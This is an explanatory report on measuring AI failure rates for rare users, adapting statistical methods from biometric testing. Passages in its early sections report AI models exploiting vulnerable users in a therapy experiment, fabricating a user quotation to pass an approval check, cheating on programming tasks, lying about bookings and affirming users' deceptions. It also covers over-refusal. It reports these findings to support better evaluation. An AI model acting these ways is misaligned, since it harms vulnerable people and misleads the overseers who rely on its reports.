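The exact grades deserve some caution because the researchers did not check the judge against a large set of human grades. A judge given details of debt, isolation and illness may mark any answer down. But Williams and colleagues noticed something similar in their own grader, which counted a model's encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only if it could see that the user was gullible. A grader without the user's profile may therefore miss targeted harm even when the test includes the right conversation.

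Giving chatbots more information about their users could make the answers safer, since a model can't adjust for an illness without being told about it. But the model in the therapy experiment used this kind of profile to select which users to harm. Developers who add a memory of the user should test whether it makes answers safer for vulnerable people and whether the model has started to exploit them.

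### Languages and dialects

ChatGPT's users are becoming more diverse in region and language, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The accuracy gaps described earlier, such as those on questions asked in Amharic, make a safety gap plausible, but evaluators can't infer one from the other. A model that understands a language poorly may be less useful to a criminal who writes in it, but also worse at noticing that someone is suicidal. It may also refuse harmless requests because a common idiom sounds like a threat. Evaluators therefore need to measure the rates of missed harm and over-refusal in each language.

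Machine-translating an English test is a cheap way to get test cases in other languages, but it would probably turn dialect and idiom into standard sentences. Native speakers should write at least some of the cases, including harmless phrases that sound alarming to outsiders. Dialect needs particular care in tests about crises, because someone who usually switches to the standard language for a machine may stop doing so when upset. Calm test conversations would not include that change.

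### Where the comparison with biometrics breaks down

A fingerprint scan normally doesn't change the matching software, so a tester can treat several attempts as measurements of the same system. But in a chat, earlier messages are part of the input to the next reply. When a user returns to the same delusion for hours, the input gradually becomes less like what the evaluator tested.

Longer conversations are riskier even without such drift. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. If the chance per reply rises to 1% halfway through, the chance for the whole conversation is 67%. A test of single replies would miss most of this risk, which falls mainly on the people who talk to chatbots longest. Evaluators should test whole conversations and report results by length. OpenAI, for example, built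 a separate set of difficult long conversations and reports that its latest models remained over 95% reliable on them.

The person harmed may also be someone other than the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the user mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. A man who asks whether he was right to deceive his wife may be pleased with an answer that harms her. Failure rates broken down by user would show which users received bad advice but not who was harmed by it, so evaluators should also record who was harmed.

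Other failures may have little to do with the user. When Claude Fable 5.1 satisfied an approval check with a quotation that the user had never written, nothing suggested that the user was unusual. The same is probably true when a model cheats on a programming task while nobody is watching. Lying about a booking is a mixed case. No user could see the failed attempt, so Williams and colleagues treat this weakness as common to everyone. But a traveller who checks for a confirmation email will discover the lie sooner than one who trusts the chatbot, so the same rate of deception can harm some users more than others.

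| Failure | Does it depend on the user? | What results by user add |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging delusions or self-harm | Often strongly | Which users the model fails, and whether it fails them repeatedly |
| Refusing legitimate help | Often | Which groups or ways of writing trigger refusals |
| Giving advice unsuited to someone's circumstances | The harm does, even if the answer doesn't | Separate grades by vulnerability |
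| Endorsing mistreatment of another person | Partly | Little about the victim, whom the tester must record separately |
| Helping with a serious crime | On the attacker's skill and persistence | Little about the harm to the public |
| Falsely reporting that a task is done | Often not | Who is able to notice |
| Secretly evading a rule during a task | Probably not | Very little, so results by type of task are more useful |

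An evaluator who isn't sure whether a failure depends on the user can run the same tasks with a varied set of user profiles. If the failure rates differ by no more than chance would produce, splitting the results by user only makes each estimate noisier, and it is better to spend the effort on more tasks. Some profiles should vary in details that seem irrelevant to safety, such as whether the user likes red, because failures may depend on details an evaluator wouldn't think to test.

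## How much testing a claim about rare users needs

Two failure rates can differ more by chance when a test includes fewer people. Most tests include few rare users, so testers need to know what conclusions a few results can support. Biometric testers use two rules of thumb, one for tests with no errors and one for tests with some errors.

### The Rule of 3 and the Rule of 30

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so the tester looks for the value of *p* at which its chance falls to 5%:

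(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

ISO/IEC illustrate the Rule of 3 with a test of 300 independent samples. If the test finds no errors, it supports an error rate of 1% or less with 95% confidence, because fewer than 1 in 20 such tests would find no errors if the true rate were above 1%.

Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, gives the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate after n error-free trials as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and finds the shortcut, 3/n, satisfactory from about 30 trials upwards. With ten trials, the shortcut gives 30% and the exact formula 26%. For 99% confidence, the shortcut becomes 4.6/n.

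The Rule of 30 covers tests that produce errors. A tester who sees at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. If 3,000 independent trials produce 30 errors, the observed rate is 1% and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. The rule works because the number of errors varies from test to test with a standard deviation of roughly its square root, which is about 5.5 for 30 errors. About 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations, which is about 9 errors, or 30% of 30.

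Greater precision requires a larger test. Getting within 10% of the true error rate with 95% confidence takes 386 errors, according to Iyer's table. He warns against reading the rule as advice to keep testing until the thirtieth error, because the tester then can't know the size of the test in advance. It is better to divide 30 by the expected error rate, which gives 3,000 trials for a rate of 1% and 30,000 for 0.1%.

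### What a random sample contains

A random sample of 1,000 users contains, on average, five people from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population. About one such sample in eight contains two or fewer. If a sample contains five and the system works for all of them, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% on the group's failure rate. So a system that fails nearly half the group could produce five successes out of five.

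The next table gives the smallest number of people who must be tested, once each and with no failures, to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a given value.

| Failure rate to rule out | Group members needed | Random sample expected to contain them |
|---|---|---|
| Above 45% | 5 | 1,000 |
| Above 10% | 29 | 5,800 |
| Above 5% | 59 | 11,800 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 59,800 |

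If one member of the group fails, the number of members required rises from 59 to 93. To measure a 5% failure rate with the precision of the Rule of 30, rather than only set an upper limit on it, a tester needs 600 members of the group, or 120,000 users chosen at random.

### Why people count for more than trials

Both rules require independent trials, and results from the same person tend to resemble each other, so asking 30 people for ten results each doesn't provide the 299 independent results needed. ISO/IEC therefore divide the uncertainty in a false non-match rate into two parts. One part comes from differences between people and shrinks only as the number of people grows, while the rest shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The first part can't be zero if some of the system's users are the "goats" that Doddington and colleagues described.

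When *n* people make the same number of attempts each, and person *i* has a failure rate of *u*ᵢ, the estimated variance of the average rate *p* is

variance = [(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) / n − p²] / (n − 1)

The part in square brackets measures how much the individual rates vary. The square root of the variance is the standard error, a typical distance between the measured rate and the true one.

The three office locks from the section on repeated failures each rejected 20 of 400 attempts by 20 people, but the rejections were distributed differently. Lock A rejected everyone at the same rate, lock B rejected one person every time, and most of lock C's rejections fell on two people.

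| Lock | Failure rate | Standard error | Independent attempts with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1.1 points | about 400 |
| C | 5% | 2.7 points | about 64 |
| B | 5% | 5.0 points | 20 |

The textbook formula for independent trials gives 1.1 points for all three. ISO/IEC note that people have sometimes misapplied it by using the number of attempts instead of the number of people.

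Before a test produces any results, the tester can guess the within-user correlation, *r*, which is the share of the variation in single results that comes from differences between people. *r* is 0 for lock A, 1 for lock B and about 0.3 for lock C.

Suppose each single result has variance *v*. When one person's *m* results are added up, the variance of the sum is *mv* for the results themselves plus *rv* for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Compared with independent results, that is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. So *m* prompts from each of *n* users are worth

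nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent prompts. Ten prompts from each of 100 users with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1,000 / 3.7, or about 270. Here are some other ways to spend 1,000 prompts at the same correlation:

| Users | Prompts from each | Worth in independent prompts | Standard error at a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7 points |
| 200 | 5 | 455 | 1.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 270 | 1.3 points |
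| 20 | 50 | 64 | 2.7 points |

However many prompts the 100 users send, they can never be worth more than 100 / 0.3, or 333.

The same problem affects tests in which nothing fails. Suppose 100 users send ten prompts each, with no failures. The Rule of 3 gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate if the 1,000 results are independent. If the system instead fails the same people every time, as lock B does, each user's second to tenth prompts add no information, and the limit is 3%. A cautious tester will report the 3% limit.

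Extra attempts per person are still useful, because one attempt is not enough to identify a goat. But the number of attempts should not depend on their results. ISO/IEC warn that their formula for unequal numbers of attempts does not apply directly if rejected people try again more often, or if frequent users improve with practice. Chatbot users do both. If the model misinterprets a request, the user may rephrase it five times or give up after one.

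### Error bars on language-model tests

Miller (2024) brought the same correction to language-model testing in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Many benchmarks contain clusters of related questions, such as several questions on one passage or one question in ten languages. To calculate the clustered variance, Miller takes every pair of results from the same cluster and multiplies their differences from the overall average. Miller then sums the products, divides by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If results within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows.

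In tests on Anthropic's models, accounting for related questions raised the standard error on the reading benchmark DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points, so its 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in each of ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it hardly changed.

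Miller's clusters are groups of questions, but the same arithmetic works with users as the clusters. If each user supplies the same number of prompts, it gives almost the same standard error as the biometric formula.

He also recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. By his formula, this halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. The same method should work with people, so if rare users are hard to find, it makes sense to have each of them try both systems.

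Later researchers mostly accept the need for error bars but disagree about how to calculate them for small tests. Miller relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects that evaluations seldom have enough independent results for that, especially as benchmarks become smaller and more specialised. For five successes out of five, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester were certain that the system never fails. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely gives an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate, much closer to the exact limit of 45%.

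Another common method is the bootstrap, which ISO/IEC suggest when the usual interval includes impossible negative rates, as it does for lock B (−5% to 15%). The tester draws 20 people at random from the original 20, allowing repeats and keeping each person's attempts together, and recalculates the failure rate. After at least 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these rates gives the interval, which for lock B is 0% to 15%. But that interval depends on the failures of one employee, and an exact calculation for one person in 20 gives an upper limit of 25%. This fits the finding in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that bootstrap intervals also do poorly on small tests.

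Government bodies have moved towards statistical models with several levels. The UK's AI Security Institute offers HiBayES, for data in which repeated answers are grouped by question, questions by subdomain, and subdomains by domain. Users could be added as another level. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, applies a related method to 22 language models and finds that it often gives narrower intervals than simple averages do. The method requires extra assumptions about the data, and the evaluator can check only some of them. NIST also finds that two language models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

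Software and practical advice appeared in July 2026. *evalci* (2026) describes a free library that calculates clustered standard errors and corrects for multiple comparisons. It argues that the statistics have existed for decades but evaluators lacked a standard tool for applying them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to report uncertainty and, where possible, to calculate beforehand how many items they need. It does not cover how to interpret results. It also suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk, which is reasonable, but these have their own bias.

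### The worst group is partly bad luck

Suppose a tester recruits 50 people from each of 20 groups, and the system's true failure rate is 5% in every group. Each group has a 3.8% chance of six or more failures, an observed rate of at least 12%. The chance that all 20 groups stay below that rate is 0.962^20, or 46%, so there is a 54% chance that at least one group reaches it. On average, the worst group shows a failure rate of about 11%, more than twice the true rate.

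There is also an 80% chance that at least one group has no failures. The tester could easily publish a 12-point gap between two groups whose true failure rates are the same.

This affects small groups most. If ten groups have 1,000 people each and ten have 50, again with a true failure rate of 5% everywhere, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the small groups will have a measured rate of 8% or more, while a group of 1,000 would almost never have one that high. A ranking of groups by measured failure rate will therefore tend to have small groups at both ends.

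A worst-group score can also be wrong in the other direction. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) examines prompt optimisation, in which software rewrites a model's instructions many times and keeps the version that scores best. Developers who want good results for every group often report the worst-group gain, which is the rise in the lowest group's accuracy. To calculate it, they select both the best prompt and the worst group from noisy data.

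In a test of toxic-comment detection, with groups defined by the identity a comment mentions, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst-group accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, the main model, by 1.9 points. To estimate how large a gain chance alone would produce, Marchenko and Somov redrew the test examples 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt was better than the original on average, and recorded the largest gain each time. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, so the 1.9-point gain was smaller than the best of 36 prompts would be expected to show by chance if none of them improved on the original.

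Some gains remained. On a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, with ten genres of text as the groups, the best gain was 3.8 points, against 1.4 expected by chance. On a toxicity test in six languages, the worst-group gain understated a real improvement. One prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, the lowest-scoring language at the start, by 6.1 points. German, which had slipped slightly, then became the lowest, so the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points and not statistically significant. Reporting the gain for the group that was worst at the start avoids this problem.

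Marchenko and Somov also tested the effect of dividing the data by shuffling the genre test's examples into ten random groups, without changing the model's answers. The number of prompts with a significant gain fell from 17 on the undivided test to zero, although the average effect stayed the same. The groups in their tests had roughly 400 to 500 examples each. With 50 per group, the noise would be about three times as large.

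Finally, they took the four prompts that had significantly helped the initially worst group and ran them on two other models. None of the four gains replicated, and some became significant losses. This is the only one of their seven proposed checks for such claims that needs new data, and it cost less than $2.50 per benchmark.

### Recruiting more people from small groups

The most direct remedy is to recruit extra rare users and weight the results, as described earlier. This tradeoff is very favorable for rare groups. Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of users and has a true failure rate of 40%, everyone else has a true failure rate of 1%, and the tester can test 1,000 people.

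| Recruits | Standard error, rare group | Standard error, weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from the rare group, 995 others | 22 points | 0.34 points |
| 300 from the rare group, 700 others | 2.8 points | 0.37 points |

The estimate for the rare group becomes almost eight times as precise, and the average loses hardly anything.

To weight the results, the tester has to know the group's share of the population, but a mistake in that share has little effect. If the true share is 1% instead of 0.5%, the average is off by about 0.2 points and the group's own rate is unaffected. It is more doubtful that the recruits resemble the rest of their group. If all 300 come through one clinic, the standard error of 2.8 points applies to that clinic's patients, not to the whole group. Recruiting more people from the same clinic would shrink the standard error but wouldn't make the sample more representative.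 Wayman and colleagues list unrepresentative sampling among the sources of uncertainty in biometric tests.

### Naming the groups before the test

A tester who names one group in advance avoids the bias that comes from picking the worst group after seeing the results. If the true error rate is 5% in every group, the named group has a 3.8% chance of showing 12% or more, compared with 54% for the worst of 20 groups.

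Testers who want to examine all 20 groups can require stronger evidence for each. The simplest way to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% is to allow each group a 0.25% chance, which raises the threshold for a group of 50 from six failures to nine. The higher threshold makes real problems easier to miss. If the system's true failure rate for a group is 15%, three times the normal rate, the tester has a 78% chance of finding six or more failures but only a 33% chance of finding nine or more.

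In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) used a better correction on real products. They had 3,991 people in the United States photograph an identity card and themselves for five services that compare the two photos. To set a margin of error, they repeatedly drew people at random from the sample and recorded the largest deviation in any of 13 groups by race, sex, age and skin tone. This accounts for people belonging to several groups at once. The margins ranged from 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points.

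One service wrongly rejected 15.8% of people overall, and its rates for Black participants and for people with darker skin were above the upper limit of 21.3%. Another rejected 10.5%, with a margin of 4.5 points, and Fatima and colleagues called it equitable because every group fell within the limits. "Equitable" is too strong, because a group with a true rate of 14%, a third higher than average, could easily fall within them too. The study could rule out very large gaps, which is useful, but it did not include people who gave up partway, and too few participants described their gender as "other" for the researchers to analyse that group.

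Naming groups in advance assumes that the tester knows which ones are likely to have high failure rates. One compromise is to search half of the participants for such groups, then measure only those groups in the other half. The split has to be by person, because if one person's prompts are in both halves, a single user with many failures can make a group look bad in both. Splitting also leaves only half the participants for the measurement, which is a serious loss for a tester with 20 rare users.

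### Borrowing information from other groups

Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves small groups furthest. Write *B* for the variance of the true rates across groups and *E* for the variance that chance adds to one group's observed rate. The group's own result gets a weight of

B / (B + E)

and the overall average gets the rest. Suppose the average failure rate is 5% and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. A group of 50 with an observed rate of 12% gets a weight of 0.30 and a pooled estimate of 7.1%. A group of 500 with the same observed rate gets a weight of 0.81 and an estimate of 10.7%. The multilevel models from NIST and the AI Security Institute work in broadly this way.

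Pooling is a sensible defence against chance results like those in the 20 identical groups. But it assumes that a group with little data is probably like the others, which is in doubt for atypical users. If two of the five people tested in a group fail, the observed failure rate is 40%, but the pooled estimate is 6.4%. If the true rate is also 40%, pooling has hidden it. Testers who pool should also publish the raw counts, and preferably pool a group only with others that might share its difficulty, such as people with different kinds of speech impairment.

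Smoothing the worst-group score doesn't help either. Marchenko and Somov tried moving each group's score towards the average and taking the mean of the worst quarter of groups. The results were more stable, but only because they ranked the prompts almost as the plain average did.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Under the Rule of 3, a harmful behaviour that never appears in the 2,300 sessions of Anthropic's behavioural audit could still occur in up to 0.13% of such sessions, or 1,300 in every million. The limit is twice that if the two sessions based on each scenario tend to have the same result.

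In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring how close the model came to failing. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each query, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers. They then measure how the highest of these estimates rise as the number of queries grows.

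In an invented example, the riskiest query in ten produces a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in 100 with probability 10⁻². If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻¹, or 10%, and the riskiest in 10,000 has 10^(−0.5), or about 32%. A tester who saw no harmful answers in 100 queries could therefore predict harmful answers in a launch with 10,000. Jones and colleagues fit such a curve to the ten highest-scoring queries in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

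They tried it on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on only 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Even a rough forecast is more useful than the alternative, which was a test with no harmful answers in it. The method underestimated the risk of the single riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very risky, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

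The forecast depends on ten data points, so a different sample of queries can change it noticeably. It also assumes that the test and the launch draw on the same mix of queries, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge may not hold if attackers adapt or people find new uses for a model. This makes the method poorly suited to rare users, though it can be used for rare outputs. If one query in 10,000 comes from speakers of a certain dialect, a test of 900 queries will probably include none of them, and the curve for the other queries won't show how the model will treat the roughly nine that appear in a launch with 90,000.

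### When the result is that nobody knows

ISO/IEC provide a chart for checking claimed error rates that has three regions: the test supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. The third region is large. If a supplier claims an error rate of 1% and a tester runs 1,000 independent comparisons, 4 or fewer errors support the claim, 16 or more refute it, and 5 to 15 do neither. Even if the true rate is 0.5%, half the claimed rate, the test has only a 44% chance of supporting the claim.

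When a group is small, the tester can often work out beforehand that it has too few people to confirm a claim. Testing five people can never show that a system fails for less than 5% of their group, because even with five successes the upper limit on the failure rate is 45%. Two failures among the five would be good evidence that the claim is false, since two or more would happen only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 5%. One failure would not be enough to confirm or reject the claim.

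If nobody fails, the tester should write "none of five people failed, and the true failure rate could be as high as 45%". "We found no gap" is also true, but most readers will take it to mean that there isn't one. Leaving the group out is worse, because nobody will know that more recruits are needed. If one of the five fails on all ten attempts, the tester still has no useful estimate for the group, but can talk to that person, who may be able to show what went wrong.

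## Tests on stored data, in staged use and in the field

A tester can ask someone what went wrong only if that person is there to ask. Many biometric tests involve no live people, because the tester runs software on photographs or fingerprints that somebody collected earlier. ISO/IEC distinguish three types of test:

- In a technology evaluation, the tester runs one or more algorithms on a stored collection of samples.
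- In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use complete systems in a setting that imitates a particular use, such as an airport checkpoint.
- In an operational evaluation, the tester measures a system in real service with its ordinary users.

The first three rows below follow an annex to the standard, and the last two follow from how each test works.

| | Technology | Scenario | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
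| What the tester controls | The samples and the software settings | The surroundings, the instructions and much of the volunteers' behaviour | Very little |
| Whether the test is repeatable | Yes, because the samples stay the same | Partly | No |
| How the tester knows the right answer | From labels on the samples | From supervising the volunteers | Only from extra checks, if there are any |
| Which exclusions the tester can see | Samples too poor to process | Volunteers whom the system cannot enrol or capture | Failed attempts, if the system records them |
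| Who is missing | Anyone without a stored sample | Anyone who didn't volunteer | Anyone who stays away |

NIST's face recognition studies are technology evaluations. This type of test is cheap to repeat and can cover the millions of people needed to measure very low false match rates. But a stored collection leaves out people the camera failed to capture. Suppose a kiosk photographs 1,000 travellers and gets no usable picture of 70. The other 930 pictures become a test set, and an algorithm fails to match nine of them. A tester who receives only those pictures can't find out about the other 70 people and reports a failure rate of 1%, although the kiosk and the algorithm together failed 7.9% of the travellers.

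Testing on stored samples also separates the software from the camera. In real use, a failed quality check can prompt another photo, and on-screen instructions can show people where to stand. ISO/IEC warn that a test on a common set of samples may therefore misjudge the whole system and favour some products over others.

Operational evaluations include all of this, but the tester often doesn't know who each person really is. If a passport gate rejects 3% of travellers, some of them may be impostors, and any impostor who gets through is recorded as a success. ISO/IEC mention that some buyers run all three types of evaluation in turn, narrowing the choice of systems at each step.

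### The Homeland Security rallies

The US Department of Homeland Security has run scenario evaluations called biometric technology rallies since 2018, at a test facility in Maryland. Companies submit cameras or matching algorithms, and the testers try them in combination. Untrained volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint without help from staff. The main measure is the share of volunteers whom a combination photographs and correctly identifies, with 95% as the minimum.

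| Rally | Volunteers | Combinations | Results by race or skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 560 | 60 | 22 combinations reached 95% for Black volunteers without masks, and 32 for white volunteers |
| 2021 | 601 | 50 | On average, combinations identified 93% of people with darker skin and 97% with lighter skin |
| 2022 | 575 | 40 | 9 combinations reached 95% for all skin tones |

The 2020 results by race come from AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021), and that year's number of volunteers comes from Sirotin and Vemury (2021), who help run the programme. The other rows come from Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022) and Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023).

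The testers pair each camera with several algorithms, so they can tell whether a failure arose when the camera took the picture or when the algorithm tried to match it. In 2021 about three-quarters of the errors arose at capture. In 2022, when volunteers walked through in groups, the testers attributed 97% of errors to the camera, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*. All but a few of the algorithms matched at least 99% of the usable pictures.

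The best combination of camera and algorithm in 2022 identified 97.4% of people and missed 26 in every 1,000. If its errors split in the same way as the overall total, the camera caused about 25 of those misses and the algorithm one. A test on the stored pictures would have found only the algorithm's error. Arun Vemury, who leads the programme, said that from NIST's evaluations "you don't realize that cameras are a problem" (Nextgov, *DHS's Biometric Rally Reveals Strong Capabilities Reliant on Camera Configuration*, 2023).

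The camera also caused much of the difference between skin tones. Darker skin reflects less light, so a badly adjusted camera underexposes it, and the same camera may overexpose very light skin. People with medium skin tones had the best results in 2022. Across all combinations, the systems identified 91.4% of people with darker skin in groups of two and 88.8% in groups of four.

The testers measured skin tone with a colour meter held to the face, which let them compare its effect with that of race. Sirotin and Vemury modelled volunteers' scores against their own reference pictures in 148 combinations from 2019 and 2020. Skin lightness helped predict the score in 61% of the combinations, while self-reported race did so in only 6%. Taller people also tended to score lower, probably because of the camera's height. Men often scored higher than women, but this difference appeared less than half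 as often when the reference picture came from the same day, which suggests that changes in appearance over time caused a good part of it.

By November 2022 the programme had found that skin tone affected scores in 85 of 158 combinations. In *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, Vemury and Sirotin (2022) also report that cameras more often failed to get a usable picture of people with darker skin. But exposure doesn't explain every racial gap. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) cites a study in which African Americans had a higher false match rate than white people, and skin tone did not account for the difference.

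The 2022 result of "97% of errors" is less general than it sounds. The 40 combinations came from ten algorithms and only four cameras, because two of the six camera systems entered in the rally dropped out. Cameras caused most of the errors in 36 combinations. The other four could all come from one weak algorithm paired with each camera, and the testers did mention an algorithm that performed badly. The rally is therefore good evidence about those four cameras but weaker evidence about cameras in general.

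A newer rally revealed problems that a tester would have missed by checking only the cameras, which were the weak point in 2022. Volunteers (1,632 of them, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*) took selfies on smartphones, and 16 systems compared the selfies with the photo on an identity document. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, taking the selfie caused hardly any trouble, but some systems failed to extract the face from the document. For a couple of vendors, those failures were more common in some demographic groups than in others. Three vendors wrongly rejected more than half of the genuine pairs.

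### A fault that good photographs hid

The same laboratory later tested two airport-style kiosks that were already in limited use. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025), 624 volunteers used both kiosks. Kiosk A failed to get a usable picture of two people (0.32%), while Kiosk B failed with 44 (7.05%).

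Kiosk B failed with 24% of people who wore something on their head, compared with 5% of those who did not, and with 15% of people who wore glasses, compared with 3% of those who did not. An operator can ask people to take off a hat, but people can't change their skin tone or age. For someone of average age without headwear or glasses, a statistical model estimated a failure rate of 0.45% with the lightest skin in the sample and 8.03% with the darkest.

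Kiosk B found faces with an old method from OpenCV, a free software library that developers download over half a million times a day. To test whether this method caused the problem, the researchers ran it and two alternatives on two other sets of pictures of the same volunteers. One set came from enrolment, where each person faced the camera against a grey background, without glasses or hats. The other came from kiosk A.

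| Face detector | Faces missed in enrolment photos | Faces missed in kiosk A's photos |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's older method | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib, another free library | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

A developer who tested the old OpenCV method on the enrolment photos would have thought it almost perfect. In kiosk A's photos, however, the modelled chance that it would miss a face rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. The enrolment photos already included every volunteer, dark-skinned and light-skinned, so the developer needed photos taken in the conditions of real use, not a more diverse set of people, to expose the fault.

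Cook and colleagues left kiosk B's pictures out of this comparison because the kiosk had failed to capture many of the relevant people.

The design has one flaw. Everybody used kiosk A before kiosk B, whereas ISO/IEC advise testers to randomize the order, since practice on one device can change how people use the next. The order probably didn't cause the gap, because practice should have improved results on kiosk B, and the old method failed on kiosk A's photos too.

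### The Home Office trials

British officials wanted visitors to record their own faces and fingerprints before travelling, without help. The Home Office's *Biometric self-enrolment feasibility trials* (2022) describes tests in Manchester in late 2021 with 545 participants. The tests covered 14 kiosks from five suppliers and 13 phone apps on close to 100 phones. Staff also recorded everyone's face and fingerprints with existing equipment, so that the results could be compared with reliable recordings.

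All five suppliers' kiosks had completion rates above 90%, and the best reached 97%. The success rate for face capture varied between ethnic groups by 5% on the best kiosk and 25% on the worst. Fingerprint capture worked less often for older people and people less used to technology.

The apps failed more often, mostly because the phone could not read the chip in the passport, a problem that no test on stored fingerprints would include. People also struggled to photograph their own thumbs with a phone's rear camera. As in the 2004 passport trial, some obstacles had little to do with biometrics.

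About 44 of the participants were Black, and about 11 belonged to the group classed as "other". With so few people, a gap of 5 points could easily be chance, but a gap of 25 points is less likely to be, unless it comes from those 11. The Home Office doesn't name the groups. It also recorded disabilities, missing fingers and damaged skin, but published no separate results for them.

The setting suited kiosks better than apps. The organisers put up background panels and blinds and controlled the lighting, so conditions stayed the same all week. Constant conditions make suppliers easier to compare, but a person using the app at home may have a dim lamp, a cluttered wall and nobody to explain how to hold the phone. The apps could well fail more often in real use. Vemury similarly expects more errors, particularly human errors, when systems move from the laboratory into the field.

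### The AI counterparts

AI evaluators have all three types of test, though they rely heavily on one.

| Biometric test | AI counterpart | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Benchmark of stored questions | Wrong answers to clear requests | Requests that users never managed to express |
| Scenario | Study in which people use the model for set tasks | Misunderstandings, abandoned attempts, advice that users misread | People who don't take part, and changes over months of use |
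| Operational | Monitoring in deployment | Problems nobody planned for, and rare outputs | What users wanted, and people who have stopped using the service |

A public benchmark only roughly matches a technology evaluation. ISO/IEC require the samples in a technology evaluation to be new to the developers, but a benchmark's questions may be in a model's training data. A benchmark is also less repeatable than a test on stored photographs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and the provider can replace the model with a new version.

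A benchmark question corresponds to a stored sample in biometric testing. Somebody has already decided which facts matter and written them down clearly. A real user has to do this alone, which may be the hardest part of using the system for someone with aphasia or little practice in writing. Adding questions in a rare dialect helps only partly, because they still come from people who managed to write them.

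Monitoring covers real users but has the same weakness as the records of a passport gate. If someone asks one question and leaves, monitoring doesn't show whether they got what they needed or gave up. The browser extension of Ojewale and colleagues, described earlier, addresses this by asking users whether the conversation met their goal.

### Good medical answers, poor results for users

The clearest demonstration that a benchmark can fail to reflect how a system performs with real users is a randomised study led by the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026). It gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical cases to act out, from a set of ten. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand.

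The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four arms. In three arms, participants used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). In the control arm, they used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
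| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. On their own, the models identified the likely conditions in almost every case, but the success rate was about 60 percentage points lower when a person had to describe the symptoms and interpret the reply. Participants often left out important details, and some did not use the model's correct suggestions.

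This closely resembles the 2022 rally, where nearly flawless algorithms depended on cameras that often gave them no usable image. On a benchmark, the models would have scored 94.9%. That result would also have led the developer to work on the wrong problem, since more medical knowledge could add at most five points to the score.

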